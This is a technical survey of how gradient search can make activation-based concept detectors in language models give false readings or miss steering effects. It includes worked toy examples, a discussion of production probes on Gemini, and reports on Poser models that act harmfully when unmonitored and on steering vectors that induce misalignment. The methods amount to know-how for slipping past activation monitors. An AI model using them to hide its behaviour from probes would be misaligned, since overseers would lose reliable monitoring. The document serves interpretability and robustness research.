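# Adversarial robustness of activation-based concept detectors in large language models

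## Activations, concept detectors and steering vectors

A concept detector is a function that takes numbers from inside a language model and reports whether a concept, such as "birds" or "the user is male", is present in them. Interpretability researchers build detectors to study what a model represents, and companies have started running them on live products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors for cyber-attack requests that Google runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. A detector is adversarially robust if it stays accurate even when someone deliberately searches for cases that make it wrong. The search can be over the model's internal numbers themselves, for values at which the detector reports birds while the model keeps writing about something else, or reports no birds while the model writes about them. Such cases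 help determine whether a detector that is nearly always right on ordinary text measures the concept or something that usually accompanies it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" and allows for concepts that have no natural human description. Nearly all the detectors discussed here target concepts that people can name.

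### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation, written h, is the vector for one token at one layer. Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model used in many of the experiments, has 26 layers, and its vectors are 2,304 numbers long.

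In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not replace the activation. It computes an update and adds it. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the activation at layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

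where h_0 is the token's starting vector. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it with a linear projection and writes to it by addition.

Two properties of the residual stream matter for detectors. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so an activation can contain information that nothing downstream uses. The choice of coordinates is also arbitrary, because rotating the space and adjusting the weights to match would give the same model. A concept is therefore more likely to lie along some direction than to correspond to one of the 2,304 coordinates. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this and treats an activation as roughly a weighted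 sum of concept directions. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

### Kinds of concept detector

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, defines a detector as any function from an activation to a label. The reading is the detector's output, which can be a score, a probability or a sentence.

The simplest detector projects the activation h onto a direction d that represents the concept. Its output is the dot product h·d, and a user who wants a yes-or-no answer compares this score with a chosen threshold.

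A probe is a small classifier. A linear probe computes a score w·h + b from an activation vector h and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Researchers fit w and b on activations from labelled examples, so w becomes whatever direction separates those examples well. For long prompts, they also need a rule for combining token scores, such as taking the average or maximum. Some probes replace the linear score with a small neural network.

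Sparse autoencoders need no labels. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes an encoder that computes a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), a long vector that is mostly zeros, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation h as W_dec a + b_dec. Here σ is a function that sets small values to zero, not the sigmoid. Each entry of a is a feature, which researchers usually name by looking at the text that activates it most. Each feature has one vector in the encoder for reading and another in the decoder for writing, and the two need not point in the same direction.

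Two other kinds of detector produce text, and no single w summarises either of them. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example question "Is this a positive sentiment?" *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which pairs a model that describes an activation in text with one that rebuilds the activation from the text.

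### Contrastive vectors and steering

The commonest way to get a direction for a concept is to compare averages. Let x⁺ range over texts with the concept and x⁻ over texts without it. The contrastive vector is

v = mean h(x⁺) − mean h(x⁻).

Steering adds a multiple of it back while the model runs:

h becomes h + αv,

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes away from the concept.

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built steering vectors from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer letter that showed a behaviour and the other with the opposite letter. Since everything else matched, most of what was irrelevant to the behaviour should have cancelled out. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B Chat praised the idea with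 the sycophancy vector added at layer 13 (multiplier α = 2) and advised against it with the vector subtracted. The effects varied by behaviour. In the 13B model, adding the vector for corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83 on 50 held-out questions, while adding the sycophancy vector lowered the probability for sycophancy from 0.63 to 0.60. Larger multipliers degraded the text, which limits the useful range of α.

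As a toy example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (h₁, h₂), and the concept is "birds". Two passages about birds give (3, 3) and (5, 3), and two passages about other things give (1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 3) and (1, 1), so their difference is v = (3, 2). A new passage about cooking gives h = (1, 1). Steering it with α = 1 produces (4, 3), the average bird activation, and α = 0.5 produces (2.5, 2), halfway to that average.

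A probe with w = (2, 0) and b = −5 gives the cooking passage a score of 2·1 − 5 = −3, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.05. After steering with α = 1, the score is 3 and the probability 0.95. Steering shifts a linear probe's score by α(w·v), here 6, whatever the passage. A high reading on a steered activation is therefore weak evidence about the model, since steering with a positive α raises the score whenever w and v point even roughly the same way. This calculation does not show how steering affects the text the model goes on to write.

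### Decoding, reporting and use

Three questions about a concept are easy to confuse: whether it can be decoded from the activation, whether a particular detector reports it, and whether the model uses it, meaning that changing it would change what the model does.

A poor detector can miss information that is present in a model's activations. Wu and colleagues scored detectors for 500 concepts on labelled text by AUROC, the chance that a passage with the concept gets a higher score than one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Linear probes averaged 0.940 and single sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.695 on the same layers of the same two models, so the features missed much of the information that the probes found. Probes can miss information too, so a probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is absent, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out.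 A probe's success can also mislead, because a complex probe may infer features that the network itself never uses, a warning repeated in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method.

The gap between reporting and use matters most for robustness. In the terms of Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, decodability is an association between activation and concept, use is the effect of an intervention, and evidence for the association does not justify a claim about the effect. The benchmark results support this. Wu and colleagues steered with the directions that had detected concepts well, and a language model judge rated the outputs from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance and fluency combined. Contrastive vectors averaged 0.239 and probe directions 0.098, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. The two kinds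 of direction were practically tied at detection (0.942 against 0.940), so their detection scores did not indicate the difference in steering.

Shafran and Geva (2026) offer part of an explanation in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. They measured how strongly the output of four models responds to a small push along a given direction. The sensitivity was concentrated in few directions, typically the equivalent of 23 to 47 out of several thousand, and these varied with the context. Contrastive vectors had 26% more of this sensitivity than probe directions of the same length, and 90% more than random ones. When they restricted probe training to the sensitive directions, median steering performance rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. Many different directions can therefore detect a concept about equally well, and ordinary training does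 not favor the ones that influence the model's output.

Sometimes the same direction can be used to both detect a concept and control it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a vector in Gemma 2-2B that distinguished answers with markdown code fences from those without. Adding it removed the fences from every answer, and none of 100 random directions did so. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports a direction that both encodes and controls the language a model writes in, across several model families. Removing that direction did not completely erase the model's language identity, so the model must also represent the language elsewhere.

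### False readings and missed effects

Adding a vector to an activation may or may not change the probe's reading, and may or may not change the model's behaviour, which gives four combinations. In the toy case, suppose that the later layers make the model write about birds when h₂ exceeds 2.5 and do not use h₁. The probe has w = (2, 0), so its reading depends only on h₁. Each entry below gives a vector to add to the cooking passage's activation, (1, 1).

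| | Behaviour moves towards the concept | Behaviour does not move towards the concept |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector reports the concept** | Agreement: add (3, 2); reading 0.95, text about birds | **False reading**: add (3, 0); reading 0.95, no birds |
| **Detector does not report the concept** | **Missed effect**: add (0, 2); reading 0.05, text about birds | Agreement: add (0.5, 0.5); reading 0.12, no birds |

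A false reading is a vector that triggers the detector for a concept without moving behaviour towards it, and a missed effect is one that moves behaviour towards a concept without triggering the detector. Replacing the probe with a projection onto v fixes neither error here. A threshold of 11 separates the four original passages perfectly (3 and 7 against 15 and 21), but the false reading scores 14 and the missed effect scores 9, so both are still misclassified.

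Detectors can give false readings in real models even without an elaborate search. Arad and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder feature that activates on the word "primary". Amplifying the feature raises its reading by construction, but at moderate strength the generated text did not become about anything primary, and at high strength it degenerated into repeating "school". The tokens that most activated another feature were rarely related to hair, yet amplifying that feature produced fluent sentences about hair. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2-2B about real places and invented ones ("What is the capital of Norlandia?"), and the contrastive vector between the two sets separated them perfectly. Adding that vector made the model refuse less often and invent more, whereas a model that registers a place as fake should refuse more often and invent less.

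That example also shows how much the result depends on the choice of behaviour. Refusing is a sensible response to a fake place, but the experimenters decided that it counts as acting on the concept. The choice of measure also makes a false reading harder to establish than a missed effect, because a false reading requires showing that an effect did not happen, and the effect may fall outside the measure. Shafran and Geva summed effects over several output positions because some directions change later tokens but not the next one.

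The off-diagonal cells matter because a standard test set barely samples them. A passage about birds puts the concept into the activations, raises the probe's reading and makes further talk of birds likely, all at the same time. In the toy case, the probe classifies all four original passages correctly, but so would a probe that used only h₂. Accuracy could not distinguish the two even with a thousand more passages of the same sort. Better test sets help with narrower confusions. Wu and colleagues included passages that use a related word in an unrelated sense, which catches detectors that respond only to the word. Barez and colleagues recommend control tasks, which retrain the probe on random labels to check that its success is not due only to its flexibility. A probe could pass both checks and still depend on a part of the activation that the model does not use.

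Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to having two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet. For a detector, the equivalent of using the magnet is setting the activation directly, so that the part the detector reads and the part the model acts on can vary independently.

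## How gradient search finds a vector that separates reading from behaviour

To set an activation directly, researchers must choose its values. In the two-number toy case, they can pick out (3, 0) and (0, 2) by eye. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so researchers search with gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. They calculate how a small change to each number would change a loss, move every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. They change only the vector and keep the weights of the model and the detector fixed.

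### The objective

Let v be the vector, and let p_v(·|x) be the model's probabilities for the next token on prompt x with v added at a chosen layer. The search minimises

L(v) = L_read(v) + λ·L_beh(v) + μ‖v‖².

The reading loss L_read is small when the detector's output is the one the searcher wants. If the detector outputs a probability q(v) that the concept is present, L_read is usually −log q(v) when the searcher wants a false reading and −log(1 − q(v)) when the searcher wants a missed effect. The behaviour loss L_beh measures how far the model's outputs are from a reference, and the last term penalises long vectors. The constants λ and μ set the weights of these two terms.

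The two searches use different references. A false reading should leave the model as it was, so the reference is the unsteered model:

L_beh(v) = average over prompts x of KL(p_0(·|x) ‖ p_v(·|x)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same. For a missed effect, the vector should change the model's behaviour in the same way as a known steering vector, so the reference is the model under the original contrastive vector v₀, and p_{v₀} replaces p_0 in the formula.

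Both versions of the behaviour loss are stricter than the definitions require. A vector that made the model write about fish would count as a false reading for birds, yet the behaviour loss would penalise it heavily. Matching p_{v₀} also requires reproducing the side effects of v₀ as well as its effect on the concept. A low behaviour loss is therefore good evidence that behaviour matches the reference on those prompts, but a high loss may only reflect a change unrelated to the concept.

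The length penalty keeps the activation near values that the model and the detector normally process, but it cannot replace the behaviour loss. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, point out that steering vectors of equal length can change token probabilities by very different amounts. They add vectors just before the model's output layer and replace the length penalty with a quadratic one, uᵀFu, where u is the added vector and F is a matrix that records how sensitive the output distribution is to each direction. This penalty equals the variance of the changes that u makes to the token scores, weighted by the model's own probabilities. A vector of any length that raises every token's score by the same amount has zero penalty, because the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities gives the same result. Half of this penalty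 approximates the KL divergence for small vectors, but the approximation is not guaranteed to hold for large ones.

Two other papers address a closely related problem, in which the reading is a constraint instead of a loss. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) fixes the value of a linear probe and, among the points with that value, looks for the one that least changes the parts of the output distribution unrelated to the concept. *FishBack* (2026) looks for the edit that achieves a given concept change with the least total change in the prediction. It proves that this edit also changes the unrelated outputs least, to second order, if the concept is separable from the rest of the content in a formally defined sense. Both methods aim to change the concept in the output, whereas a search for a false reading tries to keep it unchanged.

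The constrained version is easy to solve when the detector is linear and v is small. If KL is approximately ½vᵀGv for some sensitivity matrix G, and the reading w·v must equal r, then the least disruptive vector is

v = r·G⁻¹w / (wᵀG⁻¹w).

Multiplying by G⁻¹ shrinks the components to which the model is sensitive and enlarges the others, so the solution tilts away from w towards directions that have little effect on the model's behaviour. Gradient search handles cases that this formula does not cover, such as detectors that output text, vectors too long for the approximation to hold, and many prompts across which the model's sensitivities differ.

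### One iteration

Before starting, the searcher runs the model once on every prompt to store the reference distributions. A single iteration then goes as follows.

1. Draw a small batch of prompts and run the model on them, adding v at the chosen layer and token positions. Compare the output probabilities with the stored reference to get L_beh.
2. Show the detector the vector, alone or added to ordinary activations depending on what the detector takes as input, and compute L_read.
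3. Add the three terms and use backpropagation to find the gradient ∇L(v), which says how the total would respond to a small change in each number of v. The gradient flows back through the detector and the model's later layers but does not alter their weights.
4. Update v to v − η∇L(v), where η is the step size.
5. If the reading is past the required threshold and L_beh is the lowest so far, save v as the best candidate.

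If λ is too small, a search for a false reading may return a vector that triggers the detector but also steers the model, so it is not a counterexample. If λ is too large, v stays harmless but the reading never reaches the threshold. One remedy is to count the reading loss as zero once the detector is confident enough, as *Dreaming Vectors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does in its search against an activation oracle. The search can then use its remaining steps to lower the behaviour loss.

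A vector can also have a low loss and still work badly in use, because the loss is usually computed on existing text. *ChainSearch* (2026), a study of reasoning in a synthetic task, optimised steering vectors with the model frozen and a small penalty on the vector's squared length. The loss was the average negative log probability of the tokens in a valid final answer, given the text the unsteered model had written up to that point. The researchers chose the vector with the lowest validation loss, then tested it by letting the steered model write new responses.

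The separate test is needed because a steered model soon departs from the stored text, and each departure changes the context for everything after it. Entesari and colleagues split the gradient of the KL divergence over a whole response into two parts, one for the current token and one for the effect on later tokens. The second part shrinks with the square of the vectors' length, so it is safe to ignore when steering is weak, but not when steering is strong enough to visibly change what a model writes.

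### Starting from noise or from a contrastive vector

Many vectors may satisfy the objective equally well, and the starting vector helps determine which one the search returns. Gradient descent does not move along directions in which the loss is flat, so the starting vector's components in those directions stay the same. For convex quadratic losses, *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) proves that gradient descent with a step size below 2 divided by the largest curvature converges to the minimiser nearest its start in Euclidean distance. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) gives a similar result for a class of losses with a single finite minimum per example, and it holds even when each step uses a random subset of the data.

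This is only a guide for language models, because their losses are not quadratic and popular optimisers such as Adam rescale each coordinate separately, which can move the vector off the shortest path. A penalty on ‖v‖² also weakens the influence of the starting point, because it adds curvature in every direction. Penalising ‖v − v₀‖² instead, or stopping the search early, helps keep the solution near v₀.

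A random start suits the search for a false reading. Random directions rarely have much effect on a model, as the code-fence experiment showed, so the behaviour loss begins near zero and the search only has to raise the reading. The final vector's reading comes from the optimisation and not from examples of the concept, so the result shows what the detector classifies as the concept when no real instance is present. However, it is unsurprising in itself that such a vector fails to steer the model, because most vectors do.

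When a search for a missed effect starts from a contrastive vector v₀, the behaviour loss is initially zero because v₀ is its own reference. The search then has to lower the reading while keeping the behaviour matched to that of v₀. This is only useful if v₀ moves behaviour towards the concept, which its construction does not guarantee. *COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) shows that, under a simplifying assumption, a difference of means amounts to one gradient step on a loss that pushes apart the activations for wanted and unwanted answers. That loss does not include the model's output. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) found that steering works on average, but that its effect varies across samples and is unreliable for many behaviours. The experimenter therefore has to check v₀ on the chosen prompts, at the chosen strength, before the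 search begins. Passing this check shows that v₀ is what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle on the concept, but does not establish that the model represents the concept by that vector.

Suppose the search starts from a vector v₀ with a verified effect on behaviour and ends at v. Adding the difference δ = v − v₀ changed the detector's report but left the steered outputs roughly the same, so δ shows something that the detector responds to and the model, on the prompts tested, does not. If δ is short compared with v₀, most of the causal vector remains, and the detector's report depended on a small part of it. The distance from a noise start can't be interpreted this way, because the noise had no known effect to preserve. *Dreaming Vectors* proposes the contrastive start as a way to find missed effects, but its author did not have time to try it.

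### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose each activation has three numbers, and both the reading and the effect on behaviour are linear. The detector direction is w = (1, 0, 0), and the reading of a vector v is w·v. The behaviour gradient g = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is the direction in which a small push most increases the concept in the output, and the effect of v is g·v. Both w and g have length 1. The search starts at v₀ = (1, 0, 0), which has reading 1 and effect 0.6.

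To find a missed effect, we look for a vector v = (a, b, c) with reading 0 and effect 0.6. A reading of 0 requires a = 0. The effect is then 0.8b = 0.6, so b = 0.75. Neither condition involves c, so the solution nearest to v₀ keeps c = 0, which gives v = (0, 0.75, 0).

To find a false reading, we set the reading to 1 and the effect to 0. This gives a = 1 and 0.6 + 0.8b = 0, so b = −0.75, and the nearest solution is (1, −0.75, 0).

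| Vector | Reading | Effect | Distance from v₀ | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Missed effect, (0, 0.75, 0) | 0 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| False reading, (1, −0.75, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The two solutions add up to the starting vector, v₀. One has all of v₀'s effect on behaviour and none of its detector reading, and the other has the reverse. The vector that produces the missed effect is also orthogonal to v₀, so a vector can have zero cosine similarity with a known steering vector and still have the same effect.

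Gradient descent finds the same answer. The loss here is the sum of two squared errors, ½(w·v)² + ½(g·v − 0.6)², with a step size of 0.5 and no length penalty. At v₀ the effect is already right, so only the reading loss contributes to the first step, which moves to (0.5, 0, 0). This also halves the effect to 0.3, because v₀ had its effect through the same coordinate that the detector reads. The second step therefore also moves along g to restore the effect, and reaches (0.34, 0.12, 0). After 20 steps the vector is about (0.01, 0.74, 0). Adding a length penalty of 0.05‖v‖² moves the minimum to (0.04, 0.62, 0), where the effect is only 0.52. A small loss of effect in a real search may therefore come from the penalty rather than from a link between reading and behaviour.

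Neither solution exists when g is parallel to w, so the search fails with any starting point or optimiser. If g = kw for some non-zero k, then g·v = k(w·v) for every v. A reading of 0 therefore gives an effect of 0, which rules out the missed effect, and a reading of 1 gives an effect of k, which rules out the false reading.

Between these cases, the distance depends on the angle θ between w and g. If w and g have length 1, the nearest missed effect is (reading of v₀)/sin θ from v₀, and the nearest false reading is (effect of v₀)/sin θ from it. Here sin θ = 0.8, so the distances are 1.25 and 0.75, as in the table. If the cosine between w and g were 0.99, the nearest missed effect would be about seven times the length of v₀ away. A real activation pushed that far would probably leave the range where either function is close to linear.

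Measured directions for reading and behaviour are nearly perpendicular, which makes them easier to separate. Galeone and colleagues compared a direction for detecting invented places and people with one that makes the model refuse to answer questions about them. In four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20. If the refusal direction stands in for g, removing the reading while keeping the effect requires moving only 1% to 2% further than removing the reading alone. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports even smaller cosines in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, between 0.01 and 0.09, for probes that detect which values a text emphasises and directions that steer that emphasis. The contrastive steering vectors shift a probe's score by at most 9% as much as an equally long vector along w would, so those probes may miss their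 effects even without a search.

A small cosine between the reading and behaviour directions shows only that the two may be separable. Galeone and colleagues found that it did not predict how steerable a behaviour is. The cosine between separately built directions was near chance both for code fences, which they could steer, and for hallucinations, which they could not. They also built two detectors that each separated real from invented items almost perfectly, yet had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, so a vector that escapes one detector may still trigger another.

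### Searching on the behaviour side alone

Without the reading loss, the search becomes a way of making steering vectors. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, ran it with a single training example. Their reason was that contrastive vectors need large sets of paired texts, which are often impractical to build and may contain spurious correlations. They used one prompt x and one target text y, and compared three losses:

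- promotion, −log p_v(y|x), which makes the target more likely;
- suppression, −log(1 − p_v(y|x)), which makes it less likely;
- a mixture that promotes one text and suppresses another.

A vector that makes one string likely after one prompt may well be useless on other prompts. The hardest test of whether such vectors generalize used Poser, a testbed that Clymer and colleagues built in 2024. Its prompts describe fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can take a harmful action that serves its goals or a benign one that does not. Half of its 24 models always choose the benign action, and the other half choose the harmful one when the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring them. Clymer and colleagues had tried contrastive vectors built only from prompts on which the models behaved well. Both adding and subtracting these vectors led to harmful choices, so the vectors disrupted the models'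 choices without representing a scale from benign to harmful.

Dunefsky and Cohan optimised each vector at layer 10 of one of the deceptive models, using a single prompt on which the model had never misbehaved. A companion post, *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, gives the results on the test set. Adding the best vector switched 93.4% of benign choices to harmful ones, and subtracting it switched 83.4% of harmful choices to benign ones. Applying it with the opposite sign, which should have changed nothing, switched 1.1% of the benign choices and 15.9% of the harmful ones. Although it came from one prompt, the vector behaves much more like a scale from benign to harmful behaviour than the contrastive vector did.

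The vectors also generalised beyond the task. In a follow-up post, *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky optimised four vectors on Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, each to make the model continue a program with a different kind of harmful code. He then asked the steered model open-ended questions unrelated to code. The unsteered model never mentioned surveillance in 100 answers about what it would do as ruler of the world, while the steered models did so in 2 to 27 answers, depending on the vector. Many of the steered answers were still harmless. Steering with the code vectors alone often made the model refuse, so he added a second vector to prevent refusals. That second vector had much less effect on its own.

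In this experiment, Dunefsky first measured the log probability of the harmful code when a prompt explicitly asked for it, then trained the vector to match a fixed fraction of that value rather than maximise the code's probability. He reports that this gave more general vectors. The behaviour loss for a missed effect also matches a level the model reaches under another condition.

Vectors with similar effects were far from identical. The four code vectors had pairwise cosines between 0.217 and 0.374, well above chance in 5,120 dimensions but far below 1. A fifth vector, trained to produce a violent answer in plain English, had cosines of only about 0.08 to 0.11 with them. In another setting, Dunefsky and Cohan moved in a straight line from one optimised vector to another and found that the loss did not rise between them. The linear example suggests why both findings can be true. The vectors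 with effect 0.6 fill a plane, so two of them can point in quite different directions while every point on the line between them has the same effect.

One-shot optimisation finds a vector from the model's outputs alone, without selecting for how well it separates activations. The vector therefore provides a more independent test of a detector than a contrastive vector, which often comes from labelled texts similar to the probe's and can share the same confounds. It can also serve as the starting point v₀ for a search that includes the reading loss.

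### Choices that can mislead

The prompts in the behaviour loss define what counts as no effect. Work by Shafran and Geva shows how strongly they can matter. Let r_c be a list with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. To first order, adding v changes the total probability of the concept's tokens by a product of three factors:

σ(Jv) × σ(r_c) × corr(r_c, Jv),

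where Jv is the change in token scores, and the standard deviations σ and the correlation are weighted by the model's current probabilities. The first factor is how much v changes the scores at all. The second is small when the concept's tokens are very unlikely, or already almost certain, in this context. The third is whether the change favours those tokens. In tests on web text with 50 concepts, a low value of the second factor reduced the effect of steering by 95%, and a low value of the third could make steering suppress the concept.

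Suppose the behaviour loss uses prompts about tax law and the concept is birds. Bird words have almost no probability there, so even a vector that steers strongly towards birds in a story about a garden could appear to have no effect. While outputs stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5%. A false reading found only on neutral prompts therefore needs another test on prompts where the concept could plausibly come up. *Dreaming Vectors* used neutral prompts and suggests that prompts related to the concept might work better.

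The direction that best promotes a concept also changes with the context. Shafran and Geva found that the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine below 0.2 in most of their models. In the three-dimensional example, suppose a second prompt has the gradient g₂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The false reading (1, −0.75, 0) has no effect on the first prompt, but its effect on the second is 0.6, the same as that of v₀. A vector that works for both prompts is (1, −0.75, −0.75), which is longer. Each new prompt can add another condition, and once some combination of the gradients equals w, no false reading can satisfy all the conditions. A vector may therefore pass on five prompts only because they impose too few conditions.

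The effect of adding a vector also depends on the token position. Shafran and Geva told a model that box A is blue and box B is green, then asked for the colour of box A. Adding a "green" vector at the earlier word "green" had a first-order effect on the answer 3.2 times as large as adding it at the final position.

Steering strength can hide an effect or change its nature. Real models can have thresholds, unlike the linear example, where doubling v doubles everything. When Galeone and colleagues steered Gemma 2-2B to leave out code fences, the fences appeared in every answer below a strength of 2.5 and in none above 3.5. The vector would have seemed inert in a behaviour test at strength 2. The same kind of direction also needed different multipliers in different models: 15 in Gemma 2-2B, 5 in Qwen 2.5-1.5B and 1 in Llama 3.2-1B. Some detectors, including activation oracles, rescale every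 vector to a standard length before reading it, so their reading stays the same at all strengths while the behaviour changes.

A KL penalty in the search can hide a vector's effect on behaviour without removing it. This happened in a fine-tuning experiment in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. The researchers trained steering vectors and small weight updates to make a model give bad medical advice, and used a KL penalty to keep its answers in other domains close to normal. Without the penalty, the model also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. A strong penalty removed these while still allowing bad medical advice up to 65% of the time. With a weaker penalty, misalignment on general questions also appeared to be zero, but it returned when the researchers scaled up the trained vectors or weight updates. A vector that seems to change a detector's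 reading without changing behaviour could have the same flaw. A simple check is to test it at several times the strength used in the search.

The concept that a vector appears to promote can depend on the steering strength. In Dunefsky's code experiment, moderate steering produced answers about suppressing dissent, while strong steering produced code and talk of hacking even when the question was about ruling the world. He speculates that a weak vector combines with the context while a strong one replaces it.

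A loss based on a single target token or phrase is easy to write but defines a concept poorly. Dunefsky and Cohan began Gemma 2-2B's answer with a false statement, such as that Albert Einstein was best known as a musician. The model usually went on with "Just kidding!" and then corrected itself. Steering vectors optimised to stop this removed the phrase from all the outputs, but the model still switched to the correct facts. A loss that tracked only the phrase would therefore indicate complete success, even though the behaviour of interest, recovering from a false statement, remained.

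Answer letters cause a related problem in Poser, where the model chooses between A and B. A vector that raises the probability of one letter on one prompt could be making the model choose the harmful action or simply switch to the other answer, and a single example cannot distinguish the two. Steering at later layers did produce a vector that reversed the model's answer on every prompt. *Dreaming Vectors* optimised a vector until an oracle described the user as a man, and that vector also made the model answer in Dutch. Both vectors met the optimisation target, and their other effects became apparent only in full outputs on other prompts.

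The random seed affects both how well a vector works and how it compares with others. Dunefsky and Cohan found that vectors differing only in their training example varied widely in effectiveness. The 93.4% reported in Poser is for the best vector, although the median longer vector also performed well. With enough restarts, a search for false readings will tend to produce a vector that appears to work, by luck, on the prompts used to find it. Testing on fresh prompts guards against this, as does reporting how many seeds succeeded as well as the best result.

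Low cosines between vectors from different seeds are also easy to overinterpret. If the linear example had thousands of dimensions instead of three, with the same conditions on reading and effect, a random start of length 1 would lie almost entirely in directions that neither w nor g involves. Without a length penalty, gradient descent would leave that part unchanged. Two runs would both arrive at the missed effect (0, 0.75, …) plus their own leftover noise, and their cosine would be about 0.5625/1.5625 = 0.36. With starting noise of length 3, it would be about 0.06, even though the part of each vector that affects the reading and the outputs is identical. The vectors are therefore best compared after removing whatever can be removed without changing the reading or the outputs.

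## Gradient edits against trained probes

An older form of the search edits one real activation instead of producing a reusable vector. A researcher runs the model on a sentence up to some layer, changes the activation by gradient descent until a trained probe's prediction changes, and then runs the remaining layers on the result. The loss depends only on the probe's output and doesn't constrain the model's behaviour, so the researcher finds out afterwards whether the model's output changed to match the probe's new prediction, stayed the same or became incoherent.

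Most of these studies used BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanked-out words instead of continuing a text. Its standard version has 110 million parameters, far fewer than current leading models. The BERT results are poor evidence about how today's models handle grammar, but they still matter for the method because researchers used BERT to work out how to make such edits, how to check them and how they can give misleading results.

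### Counterfactual embeddings

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, wanted to know whether BERT uses the sentence structure that probes can decode from it. They split the model M at layer k:

M(s) = M_{k+}(M_{k−}(s)).

The first k layers, M_{k−}, turn a sentence s into activations z, and the remaining layers, M_{k+}, turn z into an output. A probe f also takes z as input and predicts the parse, meaning which words belong with which. The edit starts at z′ = z and repeats

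z′ ← z′ − η∇L(f(z′), p′),

where p′ is a different parse of the same sentence, L is the probe's loss and η is the step size. Tucker and colleagues call the result a counterfactual embedding ("embedding" here means activation), because they intend it as the activation the sentence would have had under the parse p′.

Plain gradient descent against a linear probe always adds a multiple of the probe's weight vector w to the activation. In the two-number example, the cooking passage has the activation (1, 1) and the bird probe has the weights w = (2, 0). The gradient has no component along h₂, so the edit raises h₁ until the probe classifies the passage as "birds" and leaves h₂, which determines what the model writes about, at 1.

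The study used four probes. One linear probe predicts each word's depth in the parse tree, and another predicts the distance between two words in the tree. The other two are nonlinear versions of the distance probe, with two and three layers. The researchers trained all four on every layer of two BERT models, using 5,000 examples from a corpus of hand-parsed English. They edited activations with the Adam optimiser, using a step size of 0.0001, and stopped when the probe's loss had not improved for 5,000 steps. They set no limit on how far an activation could move.

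All the test sentences were ambiguous, so both parses were legitimate.

| Set | Model | Sentences | Example | What the parse decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Word-masking | 243 | The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling | "were" or "was" |
| NP/Z | Word-masking | 60 | When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran | an adverb ("immediately") or a new subject ("she") |
| RC | Question-answering | 192 | The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge | whether the women were desperate too, or only the men |
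| NP/VP | Question-answering | 144 | The girl saw the boy with the telescope | who had the telescope |

In the word-masking model, edits using the three-layer distance probe changed predictions to match the edited syntax. At layers 4 to 21, edits towards the plural parse made plural verbs more likely than edits towards the singular parse did. On the NP/Z sentences, edits towards the adverb parse had the corresponding effect at layers 5 to 19. Edits against the depth probe produced no consistent change, although that probe also decoded syntax well.

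The question-answering model's answers mostly did not change to match the intended parse. They depended more on the edited layer than on the intended parse. The researchers checked that the edited activations encoded the intended parse trees and concluded that this model probably does not use such structure. However, the trees came from the probe's own predictions, which the edit had been optimised to change, so the check was almost certain to pass.

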